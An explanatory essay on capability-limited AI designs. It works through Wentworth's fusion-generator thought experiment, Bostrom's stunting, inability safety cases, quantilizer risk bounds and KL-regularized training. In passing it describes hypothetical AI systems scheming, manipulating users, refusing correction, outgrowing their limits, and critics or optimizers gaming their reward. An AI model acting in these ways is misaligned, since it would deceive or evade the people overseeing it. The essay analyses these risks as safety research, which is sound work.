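# Capability-limited AI designs and the trade-off between safety and usefulness

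## The fusion generator example and the ways to limit an AI system

A capability-limited AI design makes a system safer by leaving it unable to do something. Its builders might run it on slow hardware, keep a dangerous subject out of its training material, allow it only short answers, or decline to connect it to anything that acts in the world. Alignment, the better-known approach, works on the system's aims instead. Limits are attractive because a system that cannot do something will not do it, whatever its goals are and whoever is using it. But they also make the system less useful, and people build AI systems to get things done. It is still unclear how much usefulness is lost for a given amount of safety, and whether some kinds of limit sacrifice much less than others.

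In August 2020 the alignment researcher John Wentworth published a thought experiment that bears on this trade-off, *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*. A few years in the future, a user asks a language model (a program that learns to continue text) for a fusion generator that can power a house and is cheap and simple enough to build in a garage. Wentworth called the model GPT-N, after OpenAI's GPT series. The user builds GPT-N's design, finds that it works as promised, and puts the plans online, and soon the whole world has cheap, clean power. But the design can also easily be turned into a bomb. GPT-N would have confirmed this if asked, but the user never asked, and the request for a generator did not call for the information. Once the plans are in wide use, they cannot be taken back. Somebody eventually discovers the danger, and from then on anyone can build a thermonuclear weapon at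 home.

This example differs from most familiar stories of AI disaster. GPT-N delivered what the user wanted, and the generator ran. It did not scheme (feign cooperation while working towards a goal of its own), lie or seize power, and the user meant well. Two years later, in the discussion under *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022), Wentworth made a similar point about people who supervise an AI system's plans. They do not know which questions to ask, and a system has no particular reason to deceive them about effects they will never notice. Other researchers in that discussion thought that systems that do deceive were much more likely to cause a catastrophe.

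One commenter on the original post objected that garage fusion is far from reality, that a bomb-maker would also have to obtain materials and hide the work, and that biology would supply a likelier example. These are fair points, and the last makes the story more worrying. If something other than knowledge, such as access to materials, holds people back, a leaked design does less damage, and a limit that stops an AI system from producing the design adds less safety.

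### Two propositions about safety and capability

Wentworth drew several lessons from the story, two of which concern limiting AI in general. One is that probably-safe designs are easy to find if we accept that they "just can't do anything all that impressive". If GPT-N cannot design a fusion generator, none of the trouble in the story arises. The other is that the more a system can do, the more precisely and reliably its aims have to match human values, because people who cannot understand a solution cannot judge whether it is safe.

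Wentworth therefore used "impressive" more narrowly than people do in ordinary speech, to mean able to reason about systems, or solve problems, that are too complicated for humans. Speed and fluency do not count. If a program writes a thousand polite letters a minute, anyone can still read one and see what is wrong with it. But people who receive a working reactor design that no physicist had managed to produce may be able to confirm that it makes electricity without seeing what else it makes possible.

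A system also doesn't have to be good at everything to be impressive in this sense. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and which they say has an "intuitive understanding" of them far beyond any human's. Their paper sets out Google DeepMind's plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly a system that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. AlphaFold is nothing like that and cannot, for example, write a letter.

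The claim that weak designs are safe is close to common sense, and developers already rely on it. Shah and colleagues describe an "inability" safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. In an inability case, the developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities and argues from the results that it could not cause the harm even if somebody tried. Such a case could have been made for GPT-3, OpenAI's newest language model when Wentworth was writing, in the fusion example. GPT-3 could not design a working reactor, so its reactor designs could not have shown anyone how to build a bomb. The drawback is that the argument holds only while models lack the dangerous capability. Once a later model does well on the tests, the developer needs safeguards and a new argument that they work.

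Wentworth's proposition that weak systems are mostly safe does not imply his other proposition, that safe systems have to be weak. A system might be very good at one task and incapable of the rest, or it might reason very well but have no means of acting. Whether such designs escape the trade-off depends on their details. The fusion generator is a hard test for all of them because, in the story, the useful output and the dangerous output are the same document.

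### The terms, applied to the fusion case

People who argue about the story often use the same words to mean different things. Of these words, "capability" causes the least confusion. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to produce, defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently it can perform them, in specific conditions. This definition does not depend on what the system is meant to do or has done so far. GPT-N had the capability both to design a generator and to explain how the generator could become a weapon, although in the story it never gave that explanation.

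Alignment is the match between what a system aims at and what people want from it, and the difficulty is in defining "what people want". *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) separates several concepts that share the name. Under the least demanding one, a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users set, and GPT-N meets that standard. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes a user's expressed intentions from the user's preferences and values, and warns that alignment with expressed intentions may be inadequate in some situations. The fusion request is one such situation. One commenter on Wentworth's post observed that a system that had learned the user's values and acted on them would infer that the user did not really want backyard fusion if it put the world at risk. Wentworth wrote of alignment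 "to human values", a more demanding standard, which GPT-N does not meet. Some of the disagreement over whether his story concerns alignment at all is therefore about what the word means.

The term "agent" is even looser. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) contrasts a technical usage, in which an agent is typically a program that maps inputs to outputs, with Google's description of agents as software that pursues goals and completes tasks for its users. Nearly every program, including GPT-N, is an agent in the technical sense. The sense that matters for safety is closer to Google's, in which an agent chooses and carries out its own series of actions towards a goal. GPT-N only printed a design, whereas an agent told to supply a house with fusion power might order the parts, hire an electrician and publish the plans itself if publishing seemed to help.

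That makes GPT-N a tool AI, a system that answers or computes on request and leaves every action to a human user. Wentworth compared tool AI to a table saw, which is safe if and only if the person using it uses it safely. People usually can use a saw safely because they can see the blade, but the user with the fusion plans had no such warning of the danger.

An oracle is a system that is only permitted to answer questions. GPT-N behind a text window would also count as an oracle, so tools and oracles overlap a good deal. But the argument for tools is that they have no goals of their own, while an oracle might have goals, even bad ones, and its builders rely on the narrow channel to contain them. The difference hardly matters to the fusion user, since either kind of system would provide the same plans.

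Several readers of the post said that Wentworth had described misuse and mislabelled it. Misuse is harm that people do by using a working system for bad ends. A clear case would be a bomb-maker who asked GPT-N for a bomb and got one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that misaligned AGI and the misuse of aligned AGI both threaten catastrophe. They also argue that the two risks are in tension, because many current techniques for making systems follow human goals plausibly make them more useful to people with terrible goals.

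The fusion generator example is less clear. Shah and colleagues sort AI harms into four overlapping areas, and the example fits none of them neatly. In misuse, the user deliberately instructs the system to cause harm, which Wentworth's user did not do. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. GPT-N could have answered the question about bombs, so this label might apply if "knowingly" is read broadly, as these researchers read it. A mistake occurs when the system causes harm without knowing that it will, and structural risk is harm that arises from the interactions of many parties, with no single one at fault. The example has elements of both. Someone does eventually commit misuse, but that person misuses published plans, perhaps without ever having used GPT-N.

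The usual defences against misuse, vetting users and watching for hostile requests, would not catch this problem, because the user was respectable and asked only for cheap electricity. When a commenter proposed restricting the model to its designers, Wentworth agreed that restriction was necessary, since GPT-N could give weapon plans to anyone who asked. But he said it was not sufficient, because even a small, careful, well-meaning group could ask for a generator, forget to ask about bombs, and publish the design.

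The generator plans are dual-use, a term for knowledge or designs that serve both peaceful and harmful ends, because the generator can be converted into a bomb. Bengio and colleagues name energy and healthcare as typical benefits of dual-use science, and biological and chemical weapons as typical harms. The plans would be dual-use even if a human engineer had drawn them, and no change to GPT-N's motives would alter that, though a system with better motives might withhold the plans or look for a different design. Dual use also comes in degrees. Wentworth stipulated that his generator converts *easily*, and his story depends on this. If conversion took a state laboratory and ten years, the same plans would be reasonable to publish.

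### Bostrom's stunting

Before Wentworth's post, the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the concern that a limit that makes an AI safe may also make it useless, in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far surpass human intelligence. The legal scholar John Danaher summarized the relevant chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). Like Bostrom, he begins with the problem of hiring someone to act for you. A buyer who sends an agent to look at houses cannot tell how many the agent saw, and the agent will not have to live in the one they choose. The builders of a highly intelligent machine face the same problem with a much more capable agent. Bostrom sorts the remedies into motivation selection, which gives the machine suitable goals, and capability control, which limits what it can do.

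Stunting is a form of capability control that handicaps an AI system, for instance with slow hardware, less memory or restricted data. The other forms are boxing, which cuts the system off from the world; incentives, which reward cooperation; and tripwires, which shut the project down at the first sign of trouble. Bostrom objects that a system stunted too little will overcome the handicap and remain dangerous, while one stunted too much will be just another piece of "dumb" software. He also has doubts about restricting data. If the builders let a system see only facts about the chemistry of peptides (short chains of the building blocks of proteins), those facts may still imply a good deal about other subjects in ways the builders do not foresee, and a sufficiently intelligent system might work out the rest by reasoning alone.

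Bostrom and Wentworth describe somewhat different dangers. In *Superintelligence 13*, a December 2014 guide to this part of Bostrom's book for an online reading group, the difficulty is finding a level of capability at which the system is useful but cannot improve itself out of its makers' control. Such a level might exist, and a careful developer might find it. The fusion generator example makes the search harder. GPT-N never escapes its limits or tries to, but it becomes dangerous at exactly the level where it becomes useful, because designing the generator involves designing most of the bomb.

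That view treats ability as a single level. Answering a question in the reading group's guide, one participant thought a system with many capabilities, each at its own level, would be easier to stunt, since a developer could block some capabilities and leave others alone. The same participant drew up a list of taboo subjects for a stunted AI, with fusion on the same line as weapons, explosives and radioactivity. The participant conceded that the resulting machine would be of limited use, but thought it should make an excellent service robot.

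Developers can limit an AI system more precisely than with a list of prohibitions. They can limit how hard it searches for the best option (optimization), how much it may change in the world (effects), what form its answers take (outputs), whether it acts unprompted (initiative), how many fields it covers (breadth), and what it has learned and who may use it (knowledge and access). They can also limit how capable it is overall, though this may achieve little if competitors do not adopt the same limit. For each limit, one can ask whether the system could still design the generator and whether the design would also make the bomb possible.

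## Why greater capability calls for greater alignment

Some people hope to make AI systems safe by allowing them only actions that their operators can undo. This rule could work for a system that moves money or edits files, since someone can reverse a transfer or restore an old copy. But sharing information, such as plans for a fusion reactor, is irreversible. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, Wentworth starts from this fact to argue that more capable systems need closer alignment. An AI system that can't share information can do very little for anyone, so the rule must either allow the system to share the reactor plans or make it nearly worthless.

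The argument also concerns the people who receive the information, who don't fully know what they want and can't think through every consequence of a large change. Usually they lose some time or money and move on. But a person with a powerful AI system can make large changes that nobody can reverse, and may not know what to ask before making them.

Experts miss things too. In 1954 the United States tested Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear bomb that yielded 15 megatons instead of the 6 its designers expected. Michael Nielsen writes in *Which Future?* (2026) that the unexpected fallout caused many deaths and seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation. The designers knew as much about the bomb as anyone, and the size of the explosion was an obvious thing to consider.

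An AI system that imitates human judgement would have the same blind spots, and Donald Hobson, commenting on Wentworth's post, described how imitation could make them worse. In his example, any easy fusion design can become a bomb, and 99 out of 100 inventors who find one realize this and keep quiet. The other misses the danger and publishes. A language model learns from what people publish, so if asked to continue an article on how to build a fusion reactor, it will predict what that inventor would write.

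The argument's last step is that people would mainly want a very capable system for problems that are too complicated for them, which are also the problems whose dangers they are least likely to see. Users' judgement is therefore least reliable as a safeguard where the system is most useful. Wentworth concluded that either people give up the most valuable uses of AI, or the system itself has to make its answers safe.

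To illustrate this, he extended his table saw comparison, likening a person using powerful tool AI to a two-year-old playing on top of the saw. Some saws, however, stop automatically when skin touches the blade. Because their designers planned for that danger in advance, operators don't have to be perfect.

He also told a story about a bomber with identical levers, side by side, for the wing flaps and the landing gear. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the wheels by mistake. The engineers fixed the problem by putting a little rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever instead of blaming the pilots.

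Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who comments as TurnTrout, wasn't fully convinced by the lever example. The pilots made mistakes reliably because the levers were close together as well as alike. A strong tool AI would have many possible uses, and Turner saw no way to tell how close the disastrous ones lie to the ones people want. Wentworth replied with the example of a machine with many switches and dials, where a known way to extend the flaps also retracts the landing gear if an unrelated switch is in the wrong position at a particular time. This example illustrates hidden side effects better, but it doesn't answer Turner's question, because one imagined case can't show how often a useful design comes with a hidden disaster.

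### Why useful and dangerous abilities come together

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, thinks developers mostly can't avoid these problems by building a system that has the useful ability but lacks the dangerous one. In a list of dangers published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he writes that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. To drive a red car, a system has to keep to a lane, judge distances and brake in time, and none of these skills depends on the car's color. A developer could add a rule that the system must refuse to drive blue cars, but the system would still be able to drive them, and the rule would work only as well as it was enforced.

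Arbital's *Limited AGI*, a page from an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, argues that a general AI system uses the same general machinery to think about cars and planes, rather than a handcrafted module for each. Its builders therefore can't make it strong at one and weak at the other by hand. The page adds that greater ability is useful for almost any goal, so a system with goals would have reasons to outgrow its limits, and the builders would have to block this in many places.

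In the fusion generator example, the argument is that a system able to design a stable reactor must understand what would make it run out of control, because the design has to prevent that. Nielsen makes a broader claim about knowledge: "Deep understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use." interfluidity's *Alignment is confinement* (2025) quotes the line with approval. On this view, an AI system that is good at finding helpful truths will also find related dangerous ones, even if its makers mean well.

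The car example overstates the case, because a car's colour makes no difference to driving it. A reactor and a weapon share some physics but differ in much else, and a protein-folding program can't drive a car at all. Even Arbital treats some limits as easier than others, depending on where a system's abilities naturally divide, and says that builders need to understand the system's inner workings to find those divisions. The best test of how far the abilities separate is to remove one kind of knowledge from a model and measure what else it loses. Separation is nearly hopeless for Wentworth's fusion generator, though, because he stipulated that it is easy to convert into a weapon.

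If useful abilities bring dangerous ones with them, a useful system can't be safe merely because it is weak. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a nuclear reactor core, which stays safe only while its operators maintain the features that keep it from melting down. He was writing about AI systems much more powerful than GPT-N, able to kill everyone or make themselves more dangerous, but the comparison also applies to GPT-N. Unlike GPT-3, GPT-N needs a safeguard that works every time to keep it from giving out instructions for a working garage bomb.

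### Small risks over many uses

Wentworth compared precautions by designers and users to rolling dice. A designer who deals with a hazard before release rolls once, and a good roll removes the hazard for everyone, whereas a hazard left to users means another roll each time someone uses the system.

Suppose that each use has the same chance p of causing a disaster, whatever happened in earlier uses. The chance that n uses all go well is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one disaster is

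1 − (1 − p)^n.

If the chance p of a disaster in each use is 0.0001, or one in 10,000, a single use looks quite safe. But the chance of at least one disaster is about 63% after 10,000 uses and about 99% after 50,000. Making each use a hundred times safer lowers the chance over 50,000 uses to about 5%, but it still reaches 99% after five million uses. Any fixed risk per use, however small, makes a disaster almost certain if use continues indefinitely.

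Nobody knows the true value of p for requests like the fusion generator, and for most requests it must be practically zero. The n in the formula should count only requests for powerful new designs, which are a small share of all requests. Still, the formula shows why Wentworth wrote that alignment has to become more reliable as well as more precise. A failure rate of one in 10,000 would be excellent for a spelling checker but far too high for a system that provides reactor designs.

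Rohin Shah, who later led the writing of Google DeepMind's safety plan, objected to the assumption that p stays the same. He had first responded to the post by saying that nothing is inherently safe, not even a knife, and that advocates of tool AI claim only that such a system would not work against its users. After Wentworth explained further, Shah replied that people learn. He suspected that accident rates had been falling for at least the last few centuries, as people came to understand how accidents happen and took more care. Programmers, for example, now have software that helps them find their mistakes. People could treat AI the same way, and the rate of dangerous rolls might then fall exponentially.

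In the simplest version of Shah's model, the risk is p on the first use, and each later use carries r times the risk of the one before, where r is less than 1. The successive risks are p, pr, pr² and so on. The chance of at least one disaster can't be more than the sum of these risks, and the sum never exceeds

p/(1 − r).

If the first use has a 1% chance of disaster and the risk falls by a tenth with each use, then p is 0.01, r is 0.9, and the limit is 0.01/0.1, or 0.1. The total chance of disaster stays below 10% even if people use the system forever. Without learning, the risk would stay at 1% per use, and the total chance of disaster would pass 63% after 100 uses.

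Both calculations are correct, and the choice between them depends on whether people can learn fast enough from mistakes they survive. To learn from an error in this way, somebody has to notice it while it is still small. Leaded petrol is a discouraging example, because it made engines run more smoothly and a short laboratory test would not have revealed the damage it did to people over decades. The fusion plans are worse, because the first clear sign of trouble might be a bomb, and by then the plans would be everywhere. In the most extreme cases, as Yudkowsky writes in the MIRI list, people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, but they cannot learn from an error that kills them.

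There might be other ways to learn. A commenter called jmh cited the economist Ron Heiner, who argued that people evolve rules that protect them from large but infrequent dangers, so they can respect a danger without having experienced it. Another commenter, Kenny, thought people had survived mostly through luck and, until recently, very limited capabilities. Heiner's mechanism also seems slow, since rules take time to develop and a new technology may arrive before any exist. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a later reply to Wentworth's pessimism about trial and error, considers whether developers could learn more deliberately, by taking a fairly powerful system that they have more or less under control and improving it step by step until it fully accepts correction. Its author doesn't recommend trying this with a superintelligence, and expects that such an attempt would probably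 fail.

Shah's bound depends on the risk continuing to fall, but a much more capable model can design new kinds of things with new hidden dangers, and users may have to start learning again. Suppose that each generation of models starts at a 1% risk per use and that users learn as quickly as in the example above. Each generation then has about a 9.5% chance of causing a disaster over its lifetime, and the chance of at least one disaster over ten generations is about 63%. Wentworth's argument is strongest, and Shah's reply weakest, where capability grows quickly and early accidents are large.

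They disagreed less about the end goal. Shah accepted that AI systems would eventually have to do most of the safety work themselves. He thought this might not happen until well after advanced AI arrived, and that people could reasonably rely on human care for some of the work until then. Wentworth's alternative also has a weakness, since any hazard the designer misses stays in every copy of the system. Wentworth acknowledged that any approach depends on human designers asking at least some of the right questions, but he preferred having designers do this once to leaving it to every user, every time.

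### The vulnerable world objection

The commenter Noosphere89 thought Wentworth's story was about dangerous technology becoming available to everyone and had little to do with misalignment. Even if researchers solved alignment completely, misuse could still end the world.

The idea behind this objection is Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which says that at some level of technology, civilization will almost certainly be devastated unless it becomes much better at preventing individuals and states from doing harm. Bostrom's best-known illustration is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear weapon from something like a battery and some glass. Most people would never make one, but in a population of billions a few would, out of hatred, greed or curiosity, and even those few would be enough to destroy cities. Wentworth's scenario of garage warheads is almost exactly the same.

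Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, applies the hypothesis to AI. He argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is that it gives people power and lowers the barriers to dangerous technology, and that a machine escaping control is secondary. He thinks much alignment work makes things worse, because companies and armies will develop and adopt powerful systems faster if they can control them.

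Noosphere89 recommends that developers not release the trained model for anyone to download, that they control what released models can do, and that in the longer term they find ways to stop people from retraining models for weapons work. These measures would help against a user who wants a bomb but would do less to prevent harm from a well-meaning one, which is why Wentworth thought that restricting access was not enough.

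Noosphere89 is right about the world after publication. GPT-N's aims no longer matter then, and only policing, or perhaps some defence against the weapon, can help. But before publication, one person had to decide whether to share the plans, and that person did not want to arm the world. A timely warning from GPT-N might have been enough to prevent publication. Persuading one well-meaning user is much easier than policing several billion people, so alignment can help even in a vulnerable world. The warning might only delay the danger, since another inventor or AI system will find the design later if it is easy enough to find.

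An engineer working without AI could spend years inventing the same generator and overlook the same danger. When another researcher pointed this out in a later exchange, Wentworth agreed that GPT-N was basically inessential to the story. The researcher objected that ordinary precautions could reduce the problem. Inventors could take courses in anticipating the consequences of their work, submit to structured interviews, and give their designs to a red team, a group that looks for ways something could go wrong. These precautions would not catch every danger, but neither would an AI system.

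Wentworth answered that the ability to notice subtle problems has to grow along with the ability to build things. A red team of good engineers can examine a machine that other good engineers designed. But if an AI system designs a machine far beyond what people know how to reason about, the red team will need similarly superhuman reasoning, probably from an AI system. The objection is therefore strong for designs that human experts can follow, which may include many useful ones, but it weakens as designs become "impressive" in Wentworth's sense.

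SuperDaveWhite, the commenter who thought a bomb-maker's real obstacle was materials, cited a truck driver who had worked out the design of an early atomic bomb from public sources and built a copy. He asked why, if knowledge were enough, such bombs were not going off everywhere. Another commenter, lsusr, replied that the copy contained no nuclear fuel and that the driver himself had said making the fuel takes a nation-state. This correction supports SuperDaveWhite's case, since the design was available but the fuel was not. ErickBall agreed that producing the fuel has historically been slow, expensive and hard to hide, but added that there could be tricks not yet widely known.

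ErickBall's remark shows how the obstacle could fail. Materials are hard to get partly because people don't know an easier way to make them, and a capable AI system might find one. The story also contains an answer that nobody in the thread gave. Wentworth's generator is cheap and ordinary people can build it at home, so its materials must be easy to buy. If the finished generator converts easily into a bomb, every owner already has most of what a bomb-maker needs. The objection is a good reason to doubt that a garage fusion generator will ever exist, but a weaker reason to doubt what would follow if one did.

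### Asking the system about the danger

GPT-N would have confirmed the danger if its user had asked, so an obvious remedy is for users to ask, starting with a checklist. In *what are the known difficulties with this alignment approach*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant tried listing what a person might forget to mention when requesting a fusion reactor. The list included radiation, toxic chemicals, waste heat, electromagnetic interference, and a second AI system that fills the universe with reactors. The other participant suggested breaking the job into smaller tasks, such as building one auxiliary power system, and having people check each of them. The checkers would probably notice a leaking pipe, but they are less likely to notice that the generator could be turned into a bomb, because each part may be harmless and the danger may lie only in how someone could rearrange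 the whole.

In a comment on *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris proposed asking a system one very general question, which might work better than a long checklist: will people be happy with the outcomes if they take the action it has just suggested? Wentworth saw several ways for this to fail. People in large organizations might never ask. If they did, the system might not answer from its own world model, because nobody knows how to train a system to look up the literal answer there and report it. A plain text predictor would only produce whatever words usually follow such a question. The question also leaves out effects that people would never notice but would hate if they knew about them.

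A commenter called William_S found this hard to reconcile with the rest of the story, and asked how developers who can't get a truthful answer to a simple question about consequences got a reactor design that works. Ramana Kumar replied that developers can score a reactor design more easily than an answer about consequences. A sensor or a test run can show whether a generator produces power, and developers can train a system to get high scores. They have no comparable way to measure whether people will be happy with a technology once it has spread.

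William_S then proposed training a system to criticize plans. It would earn a reward of 1 if people who read its criticism became unhappy with the plan's likely outcome, and 0 otherwise. A critic of the fusion plans would therefore be rewarded for bringing up the bomb. It could also be rewarded for making good plans look bad, so William_S expected developers to need further methods, such as having AI systems debate each other, to keep its criticism accurate. He considered this hard but possibly manageable.

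The critic would help most if it knew about the danger. Leo Gao, another participant, distinguished a system that knows its plan has a terrible side effect but doesn't care from one that doesn't know. Researchers call the problem of getting a system to report what it knows "eliciting latent knowledge", and solving it would help only with the first kind of system. GPT-N is that kind, so a solution would be enough in this story, as long as the user could judge the answer.

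Wentworth doubts that users could. In 2022 he imagined a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder. One AI adviser tells the lord that the powder will explode, and another says that the enemy is performing a ceremony to see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to tell which is right. To test the first claim, he would have to mix explosives in his own yard on the advice of a machine he doesn't trust. The example is a good one, but a reactor's inventor is in a somewhat better position, because he can respond to a warning by keeping the plans private until other people have looked at them. A false alarm would then cause a delay, perhaps a long one if the design really would have given the world cheap power. A false reassurance would do much more harm, and the inventor has no easy way to detect it.

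The same difficulty affects a popular plan for the first very capable system. Razied, the commenter who wanted to restrict GPT-N to its designers, suggested that they immediately ask it how to solve alignment. Wentworth replied that they would not know what to ask to check the solution. Razied admitted that a solution might be very hard to check. Kenny thought that checking it would be among the hardest engineering challenges ever completed.

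Abram Demski, another alignment researcher in the discussion under *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, wanted to spare the user from having to think of the question. Under what he calls consent-based helpfulness, a system acts on a request only if it believes that the user wants the thing and understands what it would lead to. GPT-N would have kept discussing the generator with its user until the user understood and approved of the consequences for society. Demski preferred this to a system that learns the user's values and acts on them, because that system might pursue a slightly wrong version of the values, become too confident in it to accept correction, or manipulate the user.

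Demski's proposal fits the fusion story better than the others, because the user was willing to listen and GPT-N had the information. It would work less well for a design whose consequences are too complicated to explain. It also requires only the user's consent, although the bomb would endanger other people too. And it conflicts with some attempts to make AI safer by limiting it, since a system needs information about bombs to warn anyone about them. If a developer removed that information but left GPT-N able to design the generator, the plans would be just as dangerous, and GPT-N could no longer explain the danger to the user.

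## Limiting how hard a system optimizes and how much it changes

Demski's proposal needs a system that has knowledge of the bomb and the goal of making sure its user understands the danger. A developer who can't count on GPT-N to have that goal could instead limit how hard it searches for the best design, or how much its actions may change the world. Both limits leave its knowledge intact. Both can be written as formulas, so in simple cases developers can calculate how much they reduce the system's usefulness.

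The argument for searching less hard is that nobody can write down everything they care about, so the score a system tries to raise always leaves something out. This may hardly matter among ordinary options, but an option can reach the top of the ranking by sacrificing whatever the score omits. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. The post announced a proposal by Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, for a system that deliberately stops short of maximizing its score.

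### Quantilizers

Taylor's quantilizer picks at random from the best fraction q of ordinary options instead of taking the best one. A base distribution defines what counts as ordinary by giving each option a probability. For a system that designs reactors, this distribution might cover every design a human engineer could propose, weighted by how likely an engineer is to propose it. The quantilizer ranks the designs by expected score, keeps designs from the top down until their base probabilities add up to q, and draws one of those at random in proportion to its base probability. With q = 1, it imitates the engineers. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches a system that always takes the best design an engineer could propose.

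Write γ(a) for the probability of option a in the base distribution, and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The options it keeps have a total base probability of q. To make their probabilities add up to 1, the quantilizer multiplies each of them by 1/q, and every other option gets zero. So no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was:

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that option a would do, where c(a) is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the options gives

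Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

The left side is the expected harm from the quantilizer, and the sum on the right is the expected harm from the base distribution. A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% therefore does at most ten times the expected harm of the engineers it starts from, and drawing from the top 1% raises that limit to a hundred times.

The derivation holds whatever the harm is, even if nobody has thought of it. That makes the idea attractive for the fusion case, where the user didn't know what to ask. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to drawing at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. The draw is very likely safe even though nobody has inspected the apples, whereas a search for the most extreme apple might find the rotten one.

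Taylor also proved that quantilizing gets the highest expected score of any method that keeps to the same limit on how much likelier an option may become. A more obvious compromise is to add a bonus for resembling a human to the score and maximize the total. *When to use quantilization* explains that this has no comparable guarantee, because the system still tends to settle on one fixed action, which might contain any amount of hidden harm. MIRI points out that a "satisficer", which accepts any option above some threshold, might build a maximizer, because that can be a very effective way to pass the threshold. A quantilizer avoids this as long as building a maximizer is very unlikely under the base distribution.

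### The bound in the fusion case

Suppose a fraction p of engineers' ordinary proposals for a garage fusion generator would work, and a fraction h would be disastrous. If every working design scores above every failure, setting q to about p makes a working design nearly certain. The chance of a disaster is then at most h/p.

Suppose h is 10⁻⁷, or one proposal in ten million. If one proposal in a thousand would work, p is 10⁻³ and the bound is 10⁻⁴, so the chance of disaster is at most one in 10,000. If only one in a billion would work, p is 10⁻⁹ and the bound is 100, which guarantees nothing because a probability can never be greater than 1.

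This makes the trade-off between safety and usefulness exact. If successful designs are ten times rarer among ordinary proposals, the guarantee is ten times weaker. Wentworth's "impressive" designs are the ones that people can't produce themselves, so p, their share of ordinary proposals, is tiny almost by definition. No engineer has ever built a fusion generator in a garage, so p for such a design may be less than one in a billion.

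The user could settle for a lower chance of success by making q larger than p. A draw then succeeds with probability p/q and causes a disaster with probability at most h/q, so the bound on disasters per working design is still h/p. With p at 10⁻⁹ and q at 10⁻⁵, each draw has at most a 1% chance of disaster, but the user needs about 10,000 draws to get a working generator. A softer quantilizer helps people who are content with a few tries, or who can throw away failed designs before they do any harm.

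The figure h/p is an upper bound on the risk, reached only if all the disastrous designs score well enough to stay in the draw. If whether a design is disastrous were unrelated to its score, the quantilizer would cause a disaster as often as the engineers do, once in ten million draws, whatever the value of q.

In Wentworth's story, though, the two are closely connected. If every working garage generator converts easily into a bomb, then h is at least as large as p, the bound is at least 1, and any working design the quantilizer picks is dangerous. A quantilizer would help more if only a few working designs were dangerous but those few scored best, perhaps because the smallest and most powerful generator is also the easiest to convert. A maximizer would pick that generator, while a quantilizer usually would not.

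*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes another condition on the guarantee. The paper divides an option's value into the score and a hidden part that the score leaves out. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the hidden part can be very bad but not very good. If it can also be enormously good, hidden benefits may cancel out hidden harms in the base distribution's average, and a quantilizer may then keep the harmful options and drop the beneficial ones. In that case, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

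Donald Hobson's example of the inventors shows how this could happen with fusion. The 99 who keep quiet about the bomb do a great deal of good by doing so, but they get no credit for it under a score that rewards finished plans. Ranking by that score would discard all 99 and keep the one who published.

MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the factors of 1/q multiply when a system quantilizes each step of a job separately. With q at 0.1, a given sequence of nine choices can become up to a billion times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Quantilizing whole reactor designs is safer than quantilizing the decisions that go into them, but the base distribution then has to supply whole designs, and few of those will work.

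### Where the ordinary options come from

*Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions come from. A language model is the obvious candidate, since it learns to predict what people write. A developer could draw many answers from the model, score them, and pick one at random from the best. This takes a lot of compute when success is rare, because a one-in-a-billion design takes about a billion draws to find. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organization Forethought, one participant said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

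A model's harmful answers can also be too rare for ordinary tests to find. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that for some questions they appear only after 10,000 or more samples. The paper estimates such rates with far fewer samples by drawing from a second model that produces the harmful behaviour more often, then correcting for the difference. This amounts to measuring h. If a harmful answer appears once in 10,000 draws, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 might give it as often as once in 100. But the method requires testers to recognize a harmful answer, which the user in the fusion story couldn't do.

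*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) found a deeper problem with using a predictor of people in place of people. Developers commonly train a language model to predict text, then train it further to earn a high reward, with a penalty for drifting from the original predictor. Drift is measured by the KL divergence, in units called nats. A quantilizer that picks from the top fraction q of options has a drift of ln(1/q), so a budget of 10 nats corresponds to picking from about the top 1/22,000 of options.

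The argument concerns situations that the training data doesn't cover. Because the data leaves it uncertain what people would do there, a careful predictor gives some probability to actions they would never take, especially simple ones. A system that optimizes for reward can choose one of these actions with little drift, even if the people it imitates are entirely trustworthy. Cohen and colleagues proved this for an idealized predictor that no computer could run. They also showed that the safe amount of drift grows extremely slowly with more training data.

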